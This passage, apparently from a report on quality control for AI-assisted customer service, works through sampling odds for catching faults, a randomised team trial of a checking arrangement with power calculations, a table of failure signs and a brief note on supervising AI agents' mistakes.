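chance of including the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

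A fault in 1% of chats would almost certainly appear in the sample on the first day. A fault in 0.1% would affect about eight customers a day, and the sample would have a 55% chance of including at least one of them on the first day and 80% within two days. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Once they do, being authorised to pause the action for everyone matters more than being able to correct one chat.

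The arrangement should cover managers too. For each kind of work, one named manager should report every month on how often employees had the time set out in the table and how quickly the company fixed the faults employees reported. When an employee misses an error, the first consequence is the hour it takes to correct and explain it, as assumed in the checking model. The centre should keep these results out of pay decisions at least until it knows its measurements are reliable.

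### Testing it with randomly chosen teams

The centre could begin with refunds and warranties, where mistakes cost customers most. Suppose it has 24 claims teams of five people. It would first give every team access to the files and four minutes for each check. If only some teams got the extra time, the centre couldn't tell whether time or accountability had caused any difference in results.

It would then choose 12 teams at random to use the rest of the arrangement for 12 weeks, while the other 12 continued as before. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because people who sit together talk about planted errors and reviewers' questions. Pairing teams with similar caseloads and choosing one from each pair at random would make the groups more alike.

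The main measure should be the number of wrong letters that go out. Reviewers would read a random sample from both groups, starting with the customer's file, without knowing which team handled the case. Suppose 3% of drafts contain an error. If employees currently catch 60% of these, 12 in every 1,000 letters go out wrong. If the arrangement raises the catch rate to 80%, that falls to 6.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the centre would need about 3,900 independent letters in each group. Letters from the same team are not fully independent, because they share a team leader and habits. The usual correction is:

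effective number of letters = k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of teams in a group, m is the number of letters reviewed from each team, and ρ measures how similar letters from the same team are. If ρ is 0.001, teams' error rates would typically differ from the average by about 0.3 percentage points, and the centre would have to review about 480 letters from each team. That is 4% of a team's letters over 12 weeks. Reviewing the letters from all the teams would take about 770 hours. Reviewers would expect to find about 69 wrong letters in one group and 35 in the other.

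With only four teams in each group, even reading all 12,000 letters from every team would not quite be enough. A smaller company could run a longer trial that switches repeatedly between the two arrangements, or join with another company that uses the same tool.

The centre should decide in advance what would count as failure. A drop in wrong letters isn't enough if employees achieve it by rejecting everything or working through their breaks.

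| Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Wrong letters sent | No clear reduction compared with the other teams |
| Correct drafts rejected | Rewrites cost more time than the prevented errors are worth |
| Time for each check | Employees regularly need longer than the time allowed |
| Written reasons | The same sentence appears in many unrelated cases |
| Planted and genuine errors caught | Employees catch many more planted errors than genuine ones |
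| AI use outside the company's software | Use rises in the teams with the new arrangement |
| Stress, sick leave and resignations | Clear increases compared with the other teams |

If the arrangement prevents 6 wrong letters in 1,000 but leads to 50 more needless rewrites of ten minutes each, employees spend about 83 extra minutes on rewrites for each error prevented. The centre can use an anonymous survey to ask employees about stress and any AI tools they use on their own phones, since neither appears in the logs.

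The centre should also compare the first four weeks with the last four. Staff often pay attention to new rules at first, and an improvement that disappears by the third month would not justify the reviewers' time.

Supervision of AI agents is harder to test this way, because a centre may have only two or three supervising teams. The centre could instead choose at random which weeks each team uses the new arrangement, although habits from one week may carry over into the next. The most useful measure would be who discovers an AI agent's mistakes first. If customers still report most of them before supervisors do, the centre should narrow what the AI agents may do alone.
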